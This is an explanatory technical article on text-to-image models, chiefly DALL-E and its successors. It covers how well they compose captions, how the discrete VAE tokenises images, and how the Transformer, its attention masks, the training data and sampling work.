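# Text-to-image generation with DALL-E and its successors, and how well it composes what a caption asks for

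## The task: drawing what a caption says

A text-to-image model is a neural network that produces a picture to match a written description, called a caption or prompt. The best-known family of these models comes from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI announced DALL-E in January 2021, followed it with two more DALL-E models, and replaced them in 2025 with the GPT Image series. People now make 4 billion images a week with the company's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

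DALL-E became famous for drawing things that nobody had photographed, such as an armchair in the shape of an avocado. Pictures like this put familiar parts into an unfamiliar arrangement. Such arrangements are easy to describe, since anyone who knows the words "teapot", "whale" and "on" can describe a teapot on a whale. Whether an image model can draw them, and which kinds it can draw, is much less clear than a page of well-chosen samples suggests.

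A caption also leaves most of the picture open. OpenAI's post announcing the model, *DALL·E* (2021), says that a single caption generally fits "an infinitude of plausible images". Its example is a painting of a capybara sitting on a field at sunrise. Depending on which way the animal faces, the painting may need a shadow, which isn't in the caption. With a 3D rendering program, someone would first have to specify the position of the sun, the pose of the animal and the shape of the ground. A text-to-image model fills in these details from what it learned in training.

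The model represents a probability distribution over images given a caption, $p(\text{image} \mid \text{caption})$, and generates a picture by sampling from it. Two runs on the same caption give different pictures, and both can be right. This makes the models awkward to test. There is no single correct image to compare with, so a tester has to check whether each thing in the caption is in the picture.

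### How a network learns to do this

The training material is pairs of images and captions, mostly from the web. Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues trained DALL-E on 250 million of them, as they report in *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (2021). Training repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters (12 billion in DALL-E) so that the images in the data become more probable given their captions. Nobody marks which pixels are the cube, which word is the colour, or what "on" means. The network has to learn all of that from regularities across the pairs, and web captions are often vague or incomplete, which contributes to many of the errors described in later sections.

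There are two main ways to build the generator. An autoregressive model treats the picture as a sequence and produces it one piece at a time. The pieces are tokens, and a token is any symbol from a fixed vocabulary. OpenAI compares them to the letters of English, which are tokens from an alphabet of 26. In an image model, some tokens stand for fragments of text and others for small patches of an image. The model assigns a probability to a whole sequence by multiplying the probabilities of its steps:

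$$p(t_1, \dots, t_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

If the caption's tokens come first, each image token depends on the whole caption and on the image tokens before it. At each step, the network gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities. *Tell Me a Picture*, a short explainer on DALL-E, describes the same process.

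The network that computes these probabilities is usually a Transformer, a design from 2017 that also underlies ChatGPT. It keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and updates these vectors layer by layer. The central operation in each layer is attention, which updates each token's vector using information from other tokens. For token $i$ the result is a weighted sum, $z_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, where $v_j$ is what token $j$ contributes and the weights $a_{ij}$ add up to 1. The network computes the weights from the tokens, so they differ from caption to caption. Through attention, the network can link "red" to "cube" rather than to some other noun, and can make a patch of the image depend on the words it is meant to depict.

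A diffusion model works on the whole picture at once. During training, the program adds a known amount of random noise to an image, and the network learns to estimate that noise from the noisy image and the caption. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, removes a little of the noise the network estimates, and repeats this many times until an image remains. The randomness comes mainly from the starting noise. Shirvani (2026) writes in *Image Generation Models*, a technical history of the field, that autoregressive models train stably and adapt easily to different inputs, but are slow to produce large images because they generate one token after another. Diffusion models became the basis of many text-to-image systems, especially once engineers moved the noise removal from raw pixels to a compressed version of the image.

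A diffusion model takes in a caption through a text encoder, a network that turns the caption into vectors the generator can use. One widely used encoder comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI released together with DALL-E. CLIP has one encoder for text and one for images. OpenAI trained them on 400 million image-caption pairs so that an image and its own caption get similar vectors, while mismatched images and captions get vectors further apart. The similarity between an image's vector and a caption's vector then serves as a score for how well the image fits the caption.

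OpenAI used that score from the start to pick out good pictures. For each caption in its 2021 showcase, it generated 512 images and displayed the 32 that CLIP ranked highest, a technique known as reranking. A gallery of reranked images shows what a model can produce in several hundred attempts, so a user who generates only one image should expect worse. OpenAI has continued to show the best of several attempts, though it chooses from fewer. Many of the pictures in its *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) carry labels such as "Best of 8".

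### New to the model, or only new to the test?

Papers on image generation often describe a result as "zero-shot", a term with more than one meaning. For GPT-3, the language model on which OpenAI based DALL-E, it meant doing a task from a description alone, without extra training for that task. Ramesh and colleagues used it for a test on MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs that earlier systems, unlike DALL-E, had trained on. A fraction of the MS-COCO validation photographs were in DALL-E's training data, without their captions, but the team controlled for this and found no appreciable effect. A zero-shot result in this sense is a fair comparison between systems, but it does not show that the content of the captions was new to DALL-E. MS-COCO consists of everyday scenes, and the 250 million pairs of images and text from the web that DALL-E trained on presumably include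 many similar scenes, such as people on surfboards.

The stricter notion is compositional generalisation, which means handling a new combination of parts that the model saw individually in training but never together. *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) separates this from what it calls concept generalisation. A concept is a smallest unit of meaning, such as an object, a colour or a count. Concept generalisation means learning each concept reliably, for instance when the training data contain many pictures of two things and few of nine. If a model cannot draw nine of anything, its failure on "nine purple spheres" is not evidence about its ability to combine concepts.

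Their experiment shows how to keep these apart. They rendered scenes with one sphere and one cube, each in one of ten colours, which gives $10 \times 10 = 100$ colour pairs. They arranged the pairs in a grid and removed up to eight whole diagonals from the training data. Every colour still appeared on both shapes, whereas removing a row would have eliminated one sphere colour altogether. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) follows the same rule and explains that otherwise a test of an unseen pairing would really be a test of an unseen value.

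*Learning by Analogy* (2025) gives a formal definition of compositional generalisation. Let $\mathbf{d}$ be the list of concepts in a caption, and let $\Omega_{\text{supp}}$ be the set of such lists that the training data cover. Suppose the model's distribution $\hat{p}(\mathbf{x} \mid \mathbf{d})$ agrees with the true one, $p(\mathbf{x} \mid \mathbf{d})$, everywhere in $\Omega_{\text{supp}}$. The model generalises compositionally if the two also agree on a strictly larger set $\Omega_{\text{comp}}$. A model that gets just one additional combination right meets this definition, so the bare claim that a model "generalises compositionally" is weak. It is more useful to know how much larger $\Omega_{\text{comp}}$ is and how far its members lie from the training data.

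*What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) measures that distance by counting the factors in which a combination differs from its nearest neighbour in training. A request for a large red cube is one step away (level 1) if the closest training examples are small red cubes. It is two steps away (level 2) if the closest are small blue cubes, because the model then has to change size and colour together.

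A good picture may be memorised. A system that stored its training images and returned the closest one would look impressive on any caption that had a match. One way to check for this is to search the training data for near copies. *Compositional Discrete Latent Code for High Fidelity, Productive Diffusion Models* (2025) reports such a search for a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each generated picture, the researchers looked up the five training images with the most similar vectors. The model had drawn a teapot on a mountain, and ImageNet contains no such picture, so the model must have combined an object and a setting that appeared separately in its training data.

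Researchers can check whether a combination is new when the training data is a fixed research collection. This is nearly impossible for commercial models, because outsiders cannot search their training data. Even with open web data, it is hard to establish whether a given combination occurs, as Jeong and colleagues point out. Much of the careful evidence therefore comes from small models and scenes of coloured spheres. Researchers can prove that a combination was new in such experiments, but some doubt remains about how far the results apply to a model thousands of times larger in scope.

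Some captions only ask for ideas to be blended. In "a watercolour of a lighthouse", the style covers the entire picture, so nothing has to stay separate from anything else. The avocado armchair's two ingredients are supposed to merge into one object, and a wide range of mixtures would satisfy the caption. Composition gets harder when the ingredients must stay distinct and stand in a definite relation, as in "a peacock eating ice cream". *SEDGE* (2026) tested this caption and others like it on several recent systems, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image. The concepts often leaked into each other or brought unwanted extras, such as stray wings or birds alongside a suitcase, and in one picture the peacock merely touched the ice cream. Because these comparisons were used to promote a new method, they are better evidence of what the fault looks like than of how common it is.

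### Five demands in one short caption

"A red cube on a blue cube" has seven words and makes at least five separate demands on a picture.

The most basic requirement of a caption such as "a red cube on a blue cube" is object presence, so a red cube on a blue ball fails. The next is attribute binding, which means giving each attribute to the object it describes. Two purple cubes fail, as do two cubes that are each half red and half blue, even though the right colours appear in some form. Number is a separate requirement, because a tower of one red and two blue cubes has the right objects and colours but one cube too many. The spatial relation is wrong if the cubes stand side by side. The last requirement is role, or who does what to whom. A blue cube on a red cube has the right objects, colours, number and kind of relation, but it fails because the cubes are swapped.

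Both objects in the example are cubes, so swapping their colours produces the same picture as swapping their positions, and a viewer cannot tell whether binding or role went wrong. With "a red cube on a blue sphere", a binding error would produce a blue cube on a red sphere, while a role error would produce a blue sphere on a red cube. A test meant to identify why a model fails needs captions like this one, where the two errors produce different pictures.

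Binding attributes to objects gets harder quickly as a caption names more of them. OpenAI's example was a hedgehog wearing a red hat, yellow gloves, a blue shirt and green pants. There are $4! = 24$ ways to assign the four colours to the four garments, and only one matches the caption. According to OpenAI's post, researchers had already studied this task extensively under the name variable binding.

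Role is easiest to see with verbs. "A tiger chasing a rabbit" and "a rabbit chasing a tiger" contain the same words, so a model that registered only which words occur couldn't tell them apart. It could still do well on the first caption, because tigers are more likely than rabbits to be the ones chasing in its training pictures. A correct image for that caption is therefore weak evidence that the model used word order, and the reversed caption is a better test.

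The five demands need separate tests because a model can be good at one and poor at another. Jeong and colleagues isolate three of them. One set of scenes varies only the colours of a sphere and a cube, another varies only the number of spheres, from one to ten, and a third varies only the direction of one sphere from another.

### From the first systems to GPT Image 2.6

Researchers were generating images from captions before DALL-E. Ramesh and colleagues trace the modern work to 2015, when Mansimov and colleagues adapted DRAW, a network that builds up an image over several passes, to follow captions and found it could produce novel scenes. In 2016 Reed and colleagues got sharper images from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces pictures while another learns to tell them from real ones. Their system could also draw categories left out of its training data.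 Later teams stacked generators to raise the resolution, added attention, or supplied extra information such as the outlines of objects. They mostly used small datasets, MS-COCO and the bird photographs of CUB-200, and their pictures still had distorted objects, illogical placement and foregrounds that blended into backgrounds. Ramesh and colleagues suspected that the size of the datasets and models was limiting progress.

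DALL-E used a single autoregressive Transformer to model text and image tokens. DALL-E 2, in April 2022, switched to diffusion guided by CLIP's embeddings and produced larger, more realistic images. DALL-E 3, which came to ChatGPT in October 2023, followed long, detailed captions more closely.

In March 2025 OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and later offered the generator to developers as GPT Image 1. OpenAI said the generator could handle 10 to 20 different objects, while other systems struggled with five to eight. An addendum to GPT-4o's system card, which covers the model's risks and safeguards, describes the generator as autoregressive and contrasts it with DALL-E "as a diffusion model" (OpenAI, 2025). DALL-E 2 and 3 are diffusion models, but the original DALL-E was also autoregressive.

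New versions have come quickly since. OpenAI's *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025) introduced GPT Image 1.5 that December. It made more precise edits and worked up to four times faster. Version 2, released in April 2026, added a thinking mode that can reason and search the web before it produces the final image, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026). Version 2.5 followed in September with closer control over edits. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) also claims that it understands complex visual instructions better, but gives no figures. Version 2.6, released on November 4, 2026, is faster still and can make short animations.

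## Turning an image into a sequence of tokens

An autoregressive model generates an image one token at a time, so it needs a way to represent images as sequences of tokens. The obvious choice is to use the pixel values as tokens. A digital photograph has a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255 for every pixel, and earlier models generated small images by predicting those values in order. At DALL-E's resolution of 256×256 pixels, each image would require 196,608 tokens.

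Ramesh and colleagues rejected using pixels as tokens partly because of memory. Attention relates every token to every other, so the memory and computation it needs grow with the square of the sequence length. That length grows with the square of the image's side, as Esser, Rombach and Ommer point out in *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2020). Doubling the side therefore multiplies the memory and computation by sixteen. Transformers that worked on pixels had given promising results only for images up to about 64×64.

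Apart from using a lot of memory, training on pixels leads a model to learn local detail rather than objects, because the training objective counts every pixel equally and the easiest way to predict a pixel is from its neighbours. In *PixelCNN++*, Salimans, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) limited a pixel-by-pixel model to predicting each pixel from a patch 15 pixels wide and 8 high above it, plus a few pixels to its left. The limited model needed 3.03 bits per colour value to encode unseen test images, against 2.92 for their full model, which was the best score at the time. Yet the limited model's pictures had no overall structure. A model can thus come close to the best pixel score of its time while learning little about the objects that a caption describes.

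### The discrete VAE, step by step

DALL-E's designers therefore trained a separate network first, a discrete variational autoencoder (discrete VAE), to translate between images and a much shorter sequence of tokens. It has two halves, an encoder and a decoder, and an image passes through them as follows:

1. A 256×256 image enters the encoder, a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position. Its layers shrink the grid eightfold on each side, to 32×32 positions.
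2. At each position the encoder gives 8,192 scores, one for every token in the vocabulary.
3. The program takes the token with the highest score at each position. The image is now a grid of 1,024 whole numbers.
4. The decoder, another convolutional network, turns each token into a vector and enlarges the grid back into a 256×256 image.

Each token represents roughly an 8×8 square of pixels. The network learns what the 8,192 possible tokens represent during training. The same token can produce different pixels in different images, because the decoder's filters overlap and neighbouring tokens affect each square. Once this network is trained, the encoder converts the training images into tokens, which the Transformer learns to predict. To make a new picture, the Transformer generates tokens and the decoder converts them into pixels.

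An image has $256 \times 256 \times 3 = 196{,}608$ colour values and becomes $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ tokens, so the sequence is 192 times shorter. Bits are a fairer measure of how much information remains, since a token with 8,192 possible values carries more than a colour value with 256. The colour values take $196{,}608 \times 8 \approx 1.57$ million bits. Each token takes 13 bits, since $8{,}192 = 2^{13}$, so the grid takes $1{,}024 \times 13 = 13{,}312$ bits, about 118 times fewer. The design builds on the VQ-VAE, which van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu introduced in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017) and which compressed 128×128 images by a factor of about 43.

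### What the training maximises

Ideally, training would make the real images $x$ as probable as possible. That probability is a sum over every grid of tokens $z$ that could have produced the image, $p(x) = \sum_z p(x \mid z)\,p(z)$, and there are $8{,}192^{1024}$ grids. No computer can add that up. The way round it comes from Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, who let an encoder propose the likely codes. Write $q(z \mid x)$ for the encoder's probabilities. Then

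$$\ln p(x) = \ln \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\!\left[\frac{p(x \mid z)\,p(z)}{q(z \mid x)}\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\ln p(x \mid z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, and increasing it is a workable substitute for increasing $\ln p(x)$.

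The expectation on the right is the reconstruction term, which is high when the decoder, given the encoder's tokens, assigns high probability to the original image. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the encoder's probabilities depart from the prior $p(z)$, the distribution of tokens before the image is known. While the discrete VAE trains, the prior is uniform, so the KL term at each position equals $\ln 8{,}192$ minus the entropy of the encoder's probabilities. It is zero if the encoder gives every token equal probability and about 9 if it puts all the probability on one, so it discourages the encoder from concentrating its probability on a few tokens too early.

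DALL-E's full objective adds the caption $y$ and a weight $\beta$:

$$\ln p_{\theta,\psi}(x, y) \ge \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q_\phi(z \mid x)}\Big[\ln p_\theta(x \mid y, z) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\phi(y, z \mid x),\, p_\psi(y, z)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\phi$, $\theta$ and $\psi$ are the parameters of the encoder, the decoder and the Transformer. Ramesh and colleagues first trained $\phi$ and $\theta$ on images alone. Then they froze both and trained $\psi$, replacing the uniform prior with a learned distribution over captions and tokens. A $\beta$ greater than 1 still gives a lower bound, though a looser one, because the divergence is never negative. Ramesh and colleagues, however, write that the bound holds only for $\beta = 1$.

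### Getting a gradient through a choice

Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which calculates how the objective would change if each parameter moved slightly. This doesn't work if the encoder picks the token with the highest score. A slight change in a score usually leaves the same token on top, so the gradient is zero and gives the encoder no information about how to improve. At the exact point where another token takes over, the output jumps and there is no gradient.

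Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, replaced the hard choice with a soft one. To draw a token at random according to probabilities $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_k$, a program can add a random number $g_i$ from the Gumbel distribution to each $\ln \pi_i$ and take the largest sum. The Gumbel-softmax relaxation keeps the random numbers but gives every token a share:

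$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((\ln \pi_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} \exp\big((\ln \pi_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

The shares change smoothly with the scores, so gradients can pass through them. During training the decoder receives a blend of token vectors, weighted by these shares, instead of a single vector. The temperature $\tau$ controls how mixed the blend is. If three tokens have sums of 2, 1 and 0, their shares at $\tau = 1$ are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At $\tau = 1/16$ the leading token's share is more than 0.999999, so the blend is almost identical to that token's vector.

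Low temperatures make the gradients very noisy, while high temperatures keep them steady but train the decoder on blends that it will never receive in use. Jang and colleagues therefore start with a high temperature and gradually lower it. For DALL-E's discrete VAE, the temperature fell from $\tau = 1$ to $1/16$ over the first 150,000 of 3 million training steps. By then the relaxed objective and the true one gave about the same value on held-out images. Training typically diverged when the temperature fell linearly instead of along a cosine curve.

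The KL weight rose from 0 to 6.6 over the first 5,000 steps. A heavier KL term normally makes reconstructions worse, since it holds the encoder close to the prior, but here the final reconstruction error went down. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that with a smaller weight, noise from the relaxation causes the network to stop using much of its vocabulary early in training, which hurts the final result. They report no separate test of this explanation.

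### What the tokens lose

A grid of 13,312 bits cannot hold every detail of a photograph. In the reconstructions that Ramesh and colleagues show, the main objects stay recognisable, but the texture of a cat's fur, the writing on a shopfront and the thin lines of a drawing are sometimes distorted or missing. A red cube on a blue cube should therefore survive the compression easily, while a small sign may not. If the decoder cannot render small letters legibly, the image will not match a caption that requires them, however well the Transformer predicts the tokens.

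The loss of detail also affects the scores researchers use to compare systems. The most common is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of features that an image-recognition network extracts from real and generated images. A lower FID is better. On MS-COCO captions, DALL-E's FID was within 2 points of the best earlier system's. To test whether missing detail was hurting DALL-E's score, Ramesh and colleagues blurred the real photographs and the samples from all the systems, then computed the scores again. With a slight blur, of radius 1, DALL-E had the best FID by about 6 points, and its lead tended to widen with more blur.

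Blurring removes detail that the discrete VAE cannot reproduce, so this is decent but indirect evidence that compression worsened DALL-E's scores. Blurring also hides whatever the rival systems got wrong at a fine scale, and DALL-E's samples were chosen by reranking as the best of 512. FID does not measure whether a picture matches its caption. On the CUB-200 bird photographs, DALL-E trailed the leading system by nearly 40 points, which the team suspected was due to the specialised subject matter.

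### Codebooks, and a critic for the decoder

VQ-VAE, the 2017 model, makes its discrete choice differently. Its encoder gives one vector $z_e$ per position instead of a list of scores. The program compares that vector with a codebook, a learned table of $K$ vectors, and passes the nearest entry $e$ to the decoder. This choice blocks gradients too, and van den Oord and colleagues got past it with a cruder device called the straight-through estimator, which copies the gradient at the decoder's input directly to the encoder's output. The loss has three parts:

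$$L = -\ln p(x \mid e) + \big\|\mathrm{sg}[z_e] - e\big\|^2 + \gamma\,\big\|z_e - \mathrm{sg}[e]\big\|^2$$

The operator $\mathrm{sg}$ blocks gradients, so each squared distance updates only one of its two vectors. The middle term pulls codebook entries towards the encoder's output. The last term, with a weight $\gamma$ of 0.25, keeps the encoder's output close to the entries it selects. Because the encoder always selects a single token, the KL term is a constant $\ln K$ and can be dropped.

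The weakness of codebooks is that they can collapse, leaving a smaller vocabulary in use. As *VP-VAE* (2026) explains, entries that are never the nearest match receive no gradient and stay unused. OpenAI reported that training with the relaxation removed the need for an explicit codebook and for the usual tricks to revive dead entries, and that it scaled to large vocabularies.

Esser and colleagues kept the codebook but changed what counts as a good reconstruction. Their VQGAN compares images by the features that a recognition network extracts, not pixel by pixel, and adds a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell real patches from reconstructed ones. The decoder trains to fool it. To measure the tokeniser separately from the Transformer, they encoded and decoded ImageNet photographs and computed the FID between originals and reconstructions:

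| Tokeniser | Grid | Vocabulary | Reconstruction FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E's discrete VAE | 32×32 | 8,192 | 32.01 |
| VQGAN | 16×16 | 1,024 | 7.94 |
| VQGAN | 16×16 | 16,384 | 4.98 |
| VQGAN with Gumbel-softmax | 32×32 | 8,192 | 1.49 |

VQGAN's smallest version uses 2,560 bits per image, less than a fifth as many as DALL-E, yet has a far better FID. The version with Gumbel-softmax has the same grid, vocabulary and relaxation as DALL-E's, and its FID is 1.49 against 32.01. So the number of tokens was not DALL-E's main problem. The networks also differ in architecture and training data, which may account for part of the gap. A low FID is also limited evidence, because training with a discriminator encourages texture that looks real, and the network can invent fur that looks as real as the original but also letters that are wrong.

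Coarser tokens can even make a picture more coherent. In another experiment, Esser and colleagues kept the Transformer's window at 16×16 tokens and varied how much of a face each token covered. When the token grid was 8 times smaller than the image on each side, the faces had roughly the right layout but parts that didn't match, such as half a beard. When the grid was 16 times smaller, the faces were coherent. Compressing much further harms the reconstruction, so designers have to balance coherence against detail.

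### Image tokenisers of 2025 and 2026

*Visual Autoregressive Generation with Next Token Imagination* (2026) describes the sequence of encoder, discrete tokens, prediction and decoder as still standard for autoregressive image models. Researchers have changed nearly every part of it.

*Tokenizer-Generator Coupling in Medical Image Generation* (2026) describes two methods that avoid the problem of dead entries by removing the learned codebook. Lookup-free quantisation keeps only the sign of each number in the encoder's vector, so ten numbers give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible tokens. Finite scalar quantisation rounds each number to one of a few levels, and each combination of levels is a token, so three numbers with 8, 8 and 16 levels also give 1,024.

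One-dimensional tokenisers drop the grid and summarise the whole image in a short list of tokens that are not tied to particular locations. *2D Gaussians Meet Visual Tokenizer* (2025) cites one that uses as few as 32 tokens for a 256×256 image, compared with DALL-E's 1,024. The method in *Soft Tail-dropping for Adaptive Visual Tokenization* (2026) gives complex scenes more tokens than plain ones.

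Researchers have also returned to joint training. In early experiments on ImageNet, Ramesh and colleagues tried training the discrete VAE and the Transformer together, but this did not improve on training them in two stages. *End-to-End Autoregressive Image Generation with 1D Semantic Tokenizer* (2026) reports that joint training does improve the final images and makes the tokens easier to predict. A frozen decoder has trained only on tokens from real images, but in use it receives tokens that the Transformer has sampled, including odd combinations. *RankE* (2026) addresses this mismatch by continuing to train the decoder alongside the generator.

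Text and faces are still hard for tokenisers to preserve. *TokBench* (2025), a benchmark for this problem, measures whether text stays legible and faces identifiable after an image is encoded and decoded, with an emphasis on small text and faces. *InsightTok* (2026), a tokeniser built for text and faces, beat the existing discrete tokenisers on all of *TokBench*'s text and face measures.

How faithfully a tokeniser reconstructs images is an unreliable guide to how well a model will connect images with words. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models*, extended language models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to predict image tokens as well as text, and compared tokenisers under the same training recipe. They trained one tokeniser, UniTok, with and without an additional objective that ties its tokens to the meaning of the image.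 The objective worsened reconstruction FID from 1.86 to 2.23, but the language models learned images and text together more easily, and individual tokens became associated with the words for objects. With another tokeniser, a different discriminator improved reconstruction from 0.81 to 0.51 without consistently improving the models trained on it. These are small models working at 256×256 pixels, but tokens that correspond to objects are likely to matter more than accurate texture for a caption such as "a red cube on a blue sphere".

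## One Transformer for caption and image

The discrete VAE turns an image into 1,024 tokens. Ramesh and colleagues appended these to the caption's tokens and trained a single Transformer to predict the whole sequence in order. *Autoregressive Models in Vision* (2024), a survey of the field, contrasts this design with one that gives the caption to a dedicated text encoder. In DALL-E, the same layers process the caption and generate the image tokens.

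### From seven words to 1,280 tokens

DALL-E first converts a caption to lower case and splits it into tokens by byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging the pairs of symbols that occur together most often. Common words usually become one token and rare words several. The text vocabulary has 16,384 tokens. If each of the seven words in "a red cube on a blue sphere" is a single token, the caption fills 7 of the 256 positions reserved for text in the sequence.

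Padding fills the other 249 positions. Ramesh and colleagues had the network learn a separate padding token for each one, rather than take the simplest approach of making attention ignore them. They had compared the options on Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3.3 million captioned images. Learned padding gave a higher loss on held-out pairs but worked better on captions unlike those in the training data, which mattered more for a model meant to draw unusual things.

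The 1,024 image tokens follow in reading order, from the top left of the grid to the bottom right, which brings the sequence to 1,280. Write $t_1, \dots, t_{256}$ for the text tokens and $z_1, \dots, z_{1024}$ for the image tokens. The probability of a caption and its image together is then

$$p(t, z) = \prod_{i=1}^{256} p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}) \; \prod_{j=1}^{1024} p(z_j \mid t_1, \dots, t_{256}, z_1, \dots, z_{j-1}).$$

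The user supplies the caption, so generating an image requires only the right-hand product. *Illiterate DALL-E Learns to Compose* (2021) therefore describes DALL-E as a conditional version of Image GPT, a Transformer that generated images token by token without captions.

Training still covers both products. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$ over the tokens of each kind, and Ramesh and colleagues weighted the two averages unequally because they cared mainly about images:

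$$L = \tfrac{1}{8}\,L_{\text{text}} + \tfrac{7}{8}\,L_{\text{image}}$$

A network that gave all 8,192 image tokens equal probability would have an image loss of $\ln 8{,}192 \approx 9.0$. If it gave the correct token a probability of 1/8 each time, the loss would be about 2.1. The weighting favours individual image tokens less than it appears to, because the text has a quarter as many positions as the image. If padding counts towards the average, one text token has 4/7 the weight of one image token.

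Ding, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *CogView*, tested whether an image model needs to be trained to predict captions, using a Chinese-language model they had designed independently along the same lines as DALL-E. When they set the weight of the text loss to zero in small-scale experiments, the model produced images unrelated to the caption. They suspect that learning to predict text builds up knowledge in the network's layers that it can then use for images. Their result differs from DALL-E's approach only in emphasis, because DALL-E kept the text loss at a low weight of one eighth.

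### Sixty-four layers of attention

DALL-E's Transformer has 64 layers, and each layer runs 62 attention operations side by side. These are called heads. Each has its own learned weights, so one head could link colours to nouns while another links a patch of the image to the patch above it. A head works with vectors of 64 numbers, which makes the full vector for each token $62 \times 64 = 3{,}968$ numbers long. A Transformer layer of width $d$ has about $12d^2$ parameters, $4d^2$ in attention and $8d^2$ in the small network that follows it. Sixty-four layers therefore come to

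$$64 \times 12 \times 3{,}968^2 \approx 12.1 \text{ billion},$$

which accounts for nearly all of the model's size.

An attention mask limits which tokens each token can draw on. In DALL-E, a text token can attend to the text before it but not to the text after it. An image token can attend to all 256 text positions in every one of the 64 layers. Its access to other image tokens is much narrower and depends on the layer:

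| Mask | Layers | Earlier image tokens within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Row | 47 | The preceding ones, back to the token directly above |
| Column | 16 | Those higher up in the same column |
| Convolutional | 1 (the last) | Those inside an 11×11 square around the position |

These masks save memory and computation. With full attention, the last image token would attend to all 1,023 others in each layer, while a row mask limits it to about 32. Little is lost, because information can still cross the image in two steps. A row layer can pass it from the top left corner to the top right, and a column layer can then pass it down to the bottom right.

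Ramesh and colleagues also tried separate attention operations for the links within the text, within the image and between the two, but a single operation over all of them worked better. Since the weights in an attention operation add up to 1, more weight on the caption leaves less for the neighbouring patches when the model generates each new patch.

### How word order can affect the picture

The token for "rabbit" can attend to "tiger" and "chasing" in "a tiger chasing a rabbit", but only to the "a" before it in "a rabbit chasing a tiger". Its vector can therefore differ between the two captions after a single layer, even though they contain the same words, and every image token can attend to that vector. Similarly, the vector for "cube" in "a red cube" can include the colour from the word before it, but the vector for "red" cannot include anything about the cube, which comes later. Over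 64 layers, the network could in principle build a representation in which the cube is red and rests on the sphere, and draw each patch to match.

The design allows the network to use word order, but whether it learns to do so depends on the training data. The loss falls only when the network predicts tokens better, so training does little to teach it to use word order when the words alone already suggest who is chasing whom, as with a tiger and a rabbit. OpenAI noticed in 2021 that rewording a caption about several objects, without changing its meaning, often left the model producing no correct pictures.

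The order in which the network generates image tokens also affects the picture. For "a red cube on a blue sphere", the network usually has to draw the cube before the sphere, because the cube is higher up. It never changes a token it has already generated, so if the first patches of the cube come out blue, the later patches have to continue from a blue cube, and that attempt can't produce a correct picture.

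### The 250 million pairs

The early experiments, with models of up to 1.2 billion parameters, used only Conceptual Captions. For the full model, Ramesh and colleagues collected about 75 times as many caption-image pairs from the internet. The collection includes Conceptual Captions, text and images from Wikipedia, and a filtered part of YFCC100M, a large public set of Flickr photographs. They removed pairs whose captions were very short, not in English, or mostly boilerplate such as "photographed on" and a date. They also removed images with one side more than twice as long as the other, because the square crops used in training would probably have cut out objects mentioned in the captions.

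The training program never mirrored images, because mirroring would reverse any writing in them. This presumably also helps with spatial captions, since a caption that puts a cup to the left of a plate would be wrong for the mirrored image.

To find the test photographs that were also in this collection, the team used a model trained for the purpose to look up the closest training image to each one. They sorted the matches by closeness and chose a cut-off by hand that would miss few duplicates. About 21% of the MS-COCO validation images and 12% of the CUB-200 bird photographs had a match. Removing them made no significant difference to DALL-E's scores, so copying of test photographs does not explain those scores. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, found much the same when they repeated the check on a later OpenAI model trained on the same data. Its FID rose only from 12.24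 to 12.89, and they attribute most of that rise to having fewer photographs in the comparison.

Outsiders could not investigate further, because OpenAI released the code for the discrete VAE but not the Transformer.

Training ran on 1,024 graphics processors for 430,000 steps of 1,024 pairs each, so the network went through the collection about 1.8 times. It showed no overfitting on 606,000 images held back for checking. According to Ramesh and colleagues, the hardest part was training in 16-bit numbers, which save memory but round very small values to zero. Gradients in the later layers became small enough to be lost to this rounding. The team fixed this by giving each block of the network its own scaling factor, which kept the gradients within the range that 16 bits can represent.

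### Drawing a sample

To generate an image, the program gives the network the caption's 256 positions, then samples the 1,024 image tokens one after another, running the network once for each.

A sampling temperature $T$ controls how random the draws are. If the network gives token $k$ a score $s_k$, the program draws it with probability proportional to $\exp(s_k / T)$. At $T = 1$ the probabilities are those the network learned, and lower values favor the most likely tokens more strongly. OpenAI found that a lower temperature sometimes helped DALL-E write requested text correctly, though the pictures became simpler and less realistic. Nearly all the published results used $T = 1$. For several pictures in the showcase, repeating the caption, sometimes in different words, made the results more consistent, so some of those pictures succeeded partly because of careful prompting.

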